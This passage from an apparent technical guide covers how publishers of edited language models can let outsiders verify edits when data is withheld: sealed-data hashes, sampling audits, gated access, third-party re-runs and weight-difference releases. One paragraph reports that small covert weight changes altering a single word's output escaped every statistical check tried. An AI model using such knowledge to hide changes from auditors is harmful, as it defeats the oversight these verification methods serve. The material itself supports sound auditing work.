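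The case for restraint is that publication is irreversible and the harm often falls on people who gain nothing from the experiment, such as someone whose phone number leaks from an edited model. The rise from 600 to 6,000 models also shows how fast a technique can spread once it becomes easy to use, which is a reason to take more care with a new method than with a known one.

The decision to withhold material should therefore depend more on how available it already is than on how alarming it sounds. The argument for withholding private data is strong, and because of the leaks it also applies to the weights. But a study of whether an editing method works rarely needs a real secret, so experimenters can often use an invented fact about an invented person, which lets the publisher release everything.

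### What each substitute preserves

When a publisher does have to withhold the intervention data, outsiders may still be able to measure the edit's effect, but they can't check where the edit came from. The usual substitutes preserve different parts of that check:

| Substitute | Check that survives | What readers must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Published hash of sealed data | The data haven't changed since the hash appeared | That the editor used these data |
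| Gated access | Approved readers can repeat the edit and search the data for test questions | For everyone else, what those readers report |
| A third party's re-run | The declared data and code produce the released weights | The third party |
| Weight difference without the base model | People who have the base can compare and test both models | For everyone else, the published scores |

### Hashes of sealed data

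A publisher can publish a file's hash to commit to its contents without revealing them. After the file is released, anyone can hash it and check that the result matches the published hash. Yang and Yeung planned to do this in their July 2026 unlearning paper for one set of test phrasings, which they kept out of all training, tuning and selection and scored only once. They say they publish the set's hash and will release the set later, so readers can verify that it was fixed in advance.

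But later in the same appendix, the authors promise to add the hash in a revision. Readers of this version have only the authors' word that the set was fixed before the tests. A hash published afterwards can show only that the set has not changed since the hash was published.

Short or predictable data need extra protection. There are only ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, so a computer can hash them all and see which one matches. To prevent this, the publisher adds a long random string to the data before hashing and keeps the string secret until the release. A dishonest publisher could also hash several versions of the data and later reveal whichever looks best. Recording every hash in a public log, with a note of what it is for, makes that easier to spot.

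The publisher can also hash each document separately and let an auditor open a random sample. Liu and Tsai give the formula for checking parts of a model file in this way, and it works equally well for documents. If m of N documents are improper and the auditor opens k at random, the chance of finding at least one is

P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose 10 of 1,000 documents contain test questions. An auditor who opens 100 has a 65% chance of finding one. If only one document contains test questions, the chance falls to 10%. Sampling is therefore good at exposing widespread contamination but poor at finding a few bad documents. The auditor must choose the sample after the publisher has fixed the hashes, or the publisher could prepare clean documents for it.

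None of this shows that the editor used the sealed data. A publisher could seal a harmless file and compute the edit from a different one. To rule that out, someone has to rerun the edit with the sealed data.

### Gated access

Under gated access, people apply to the publisher and receive the material if they qualify. They can then repeat the edit, look for test questions and check whether the data match their description. The hash in the signed manifest also lets two approved readers confirm that they received the same file.

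The weak point is the choice of readers for the withheld material. If the publisher approves only colleagues, a clean report from them is weaker evidence than one from a critic. An outside body could decide on applications instead, or the publisher could state how many people applied and how many it turned down.

Publishers who fear misuse can gate an edited model in the same way. They could instead let outsiders query it through a server, which allows independent evaluation. But outsiders then can't inspect the weights or be sure which model answered, so they can't check for undeclared changes.

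### A third party's re-run

A trusted third party can run the declared code on the withheld data and sign a statement giving the hashes of the data, the code and the resulting weights. If the hash of the weights matches that of the released model, the declared code and withheld data produced that model. The statement does not show that the data are free of test questions unless the third party also looked for them.

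Compressed models show how much detail such a re-run needs. GGUF is a file format people often use to run quantized models on their own computers. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. An outsider could obtain the full-precision weights and calibration data for up to 148 of them, but none recorded the software environment fully enough for a re-run.

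Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four of these repositories. Only one file matched bit for bit when they used the information on the model cards. The cards omitted the number format the publisher had used for each array and a compiler setting that affects rounding. Once Liu and Tsai supplied both, seven of the eight files matched on one common type of processor. An exact re-run is therefore often possible, but only with settings that few publishers would think to mention.

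Before quantizing a model, publishers often run sample text through it and record statistics about which weights matter most. Liu and Tsai tried to recompute one publisher's statistics from the same text. None of the 186 entries matched exactly, although the typical difference was about 0.005%. Quantizing with the recomputed statistics still changed 141 of the model's 335 arrays.

ROME's covariance matrix C and the averages used to compute a steering vector are both statistics computed from texts. An editor should therefore save these statistics and give them to the third party along with the texts. The third party can then recompute the statistics from the texts, requiring a close match, and use the saved statistics to recompute the weights, which should match exactly.

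Accepting a close match for the weights themselves is risky. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Liu and Tsai estimate that a check which tolerates ordinary differences between computers could miss about two million small changes. That is about 15 times the number of weights in the Qwen edit, though the check might still detect changes as large as some of those. They also made small changes to the numbers for a single word, after which the model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistical checks detected the changes.

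If exact re-runs are impossible, special hardware can sign a record of which program ran on which inputs. Liu and Tsai regard this as a fallback. It would also suit edits an AI agent found by searching, because the agent can't be relied on to make the same choices again. The third party can rerun the final edit from the logs but has to rely on the signed record to know how the search went.

Readers who don't want to depend on one third party can ask for several. Liu and Tsai propose that independent groups rebuild a model and publish signed results in a public log, where nobody can quietly delete a failed match. If the data is hazardous or private, each additional group could leak it, so two or three groups may be the practical limit.

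### Releasing only the difference

A licence may let people modify a model but not redistribute it. Meta gave LLaMA to approved researchers in 2023 under a non-commercial licence of this kind. Vicuna's developers, who fine-tuned LLaMA into a chat model, published only the difference between their weights and Meta's. Users who had LLaMA added the difference to their own copy to get Vicuna.

Adapters work in a similar way today, and C2PA's guidance recommends listing the base model as one of the adapter's ingredients.

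This substitute preserves nearly everything for anyone who has the base model. They can rebuild the edited model, compare every array and test both models under the same conditions. People without the base model can see which arrays changed and by how much, but they can't run either model. The publisher can still release the base model's tensor hashes to everyone, since these don't reveal the weights.

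Rounding can introduce errors into the rebuilt model. Suppose an edit changes a weight from 0.5 to −0.001. The difference is −0.501, which bf16 rounds to −0.5, and adding that to the original gives 0 instead of −0.001. Storing the differences in 32-bit format avoids most such errors. The publisher should also list the tensor hashes of the finished model, so users can check that their rebuilt model matches the one the publisher tested.

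Releasing just the difference solves only a licensing problem. It does not protect private facts, because Sun and colleagues used the difference to find them. It also does little to prevent misuse if the base model is easy to obtain.
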